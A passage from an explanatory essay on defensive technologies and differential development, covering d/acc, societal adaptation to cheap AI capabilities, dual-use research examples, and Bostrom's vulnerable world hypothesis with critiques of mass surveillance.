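- Defensive technologies limit the harm and leave the source alone, as seat belts do.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for CFCs did.

Protective work needs much less agreement than a ban, which a single reckless laboratory can break. One funder can pay for a vaccine even if all the others refuse. Sustained support can also make protection cheap. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number sold doubled.

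In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism. He wants people to speed up technologies, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, that make it easier to protect oneself without giving a central authority more power. He still allows for delay, and suggested in a 2025 follow-up that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

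Societal adaptation is broader, covering laws and institutions as well as inventions. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that as a dangerous AI capability becomes cheaper, controlling who has it gets harder, so society also has to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. To protect against an engineered disease, companies that make DNA could screen their orders, offices could install better ventilation, and governments could pay for factories that can switch quickly to making a new vaccine.

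Much of this has to happen before anyone knows exactly what the threat will be. The three to seven months before open-weight models catch up may be too short to develop a defence. In 2020, nearly eleven months passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genome and Britain's approval of the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine. Masks and ventilation work against germs that nobody has seen yet, so governments can have them ready in advance. Preparations are further ahead in encryption, where the United States published its post-quantum standards in 2024, before anybody had a quantum computer powerful enough to make them necessary.

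Working only on alignment may not be enough, because weaker models could help someone make a disease or attack a power grid before any superintelligence exists to stop them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the opposing view, that people should work only on alignment for now because an aligned superintelligence could solve all the other problems.

### Telling defence from offence

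Inventors and governments are bad at predicting which technologies will protect people. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on how surfaces reflect radar, so they let him publish it in the 1960s. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers.

The same work often serves both purposes. When scientists make a virus more infectious to prepare a vaccine, they also make it more dangerous. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and found that DNA-screening software missed many of them. They helped to improve the software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the most worrying designs, but they had also shown how to get past the old version. Similarly, when a software company repairs a flaw, attackers can study the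 repair to find the flaw, then exploit it on machines that haven't been updated.

AI safety research has this problem too. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems on human judgements, partly to make the systems safer. The technique later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

Differential development therefore works best for inventions that directly reduce the danger and are hard to use to harm anyone, such as masks. Sandberg considers it least reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are too varied to predict. AI is such a technology, so it is easier to identify good defences against particular uses of AI than to tell which AI research is defensive.

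### A world that defences cannot protect

Some inventions may have no adequate defence. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be very hard to make, but nobody knew that beforehand. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household ingredients, some people would have done so, and cities might not have survived.

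Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better governed. He counts the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation. He attributes this danger to three features of the present world: governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing harm in secret, countries can't reliably solve shared problems, and among billions of people a few will want to cause destruction.

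If the hypothesis is true, one way out is surveillance so thorough that the police can stop almost anyone in time. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, and he accepts that such a system could entrench a tyranny. But he thinks it might be worth having if the alternative were the end of civilisation.

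Critics reply that mass surveillance could do as much harm as the dangers it is meant to prevent. A government that can see everything can also find every opponent, so a dictatorship that acquired the system might never fall. The danger may also come from the people in charge. Watching Soviet citizens more closely would not have stopped the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, because the state ran it.

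Surveillance of everyone would also make many mistakes, even with accurate software. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,200 people worldwide, is planning a massacre. If the software caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly accused only one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse about 8.2 million innocent people and still miss 82 plotters. If anyone could make the weapon at home, those 82 could still carry out their plans. Watching only people who buy certain laboratory equipment or thousands of chips would be cheaper and far less oppressive, but it works only while the dangerous invention requires something that few people buy.
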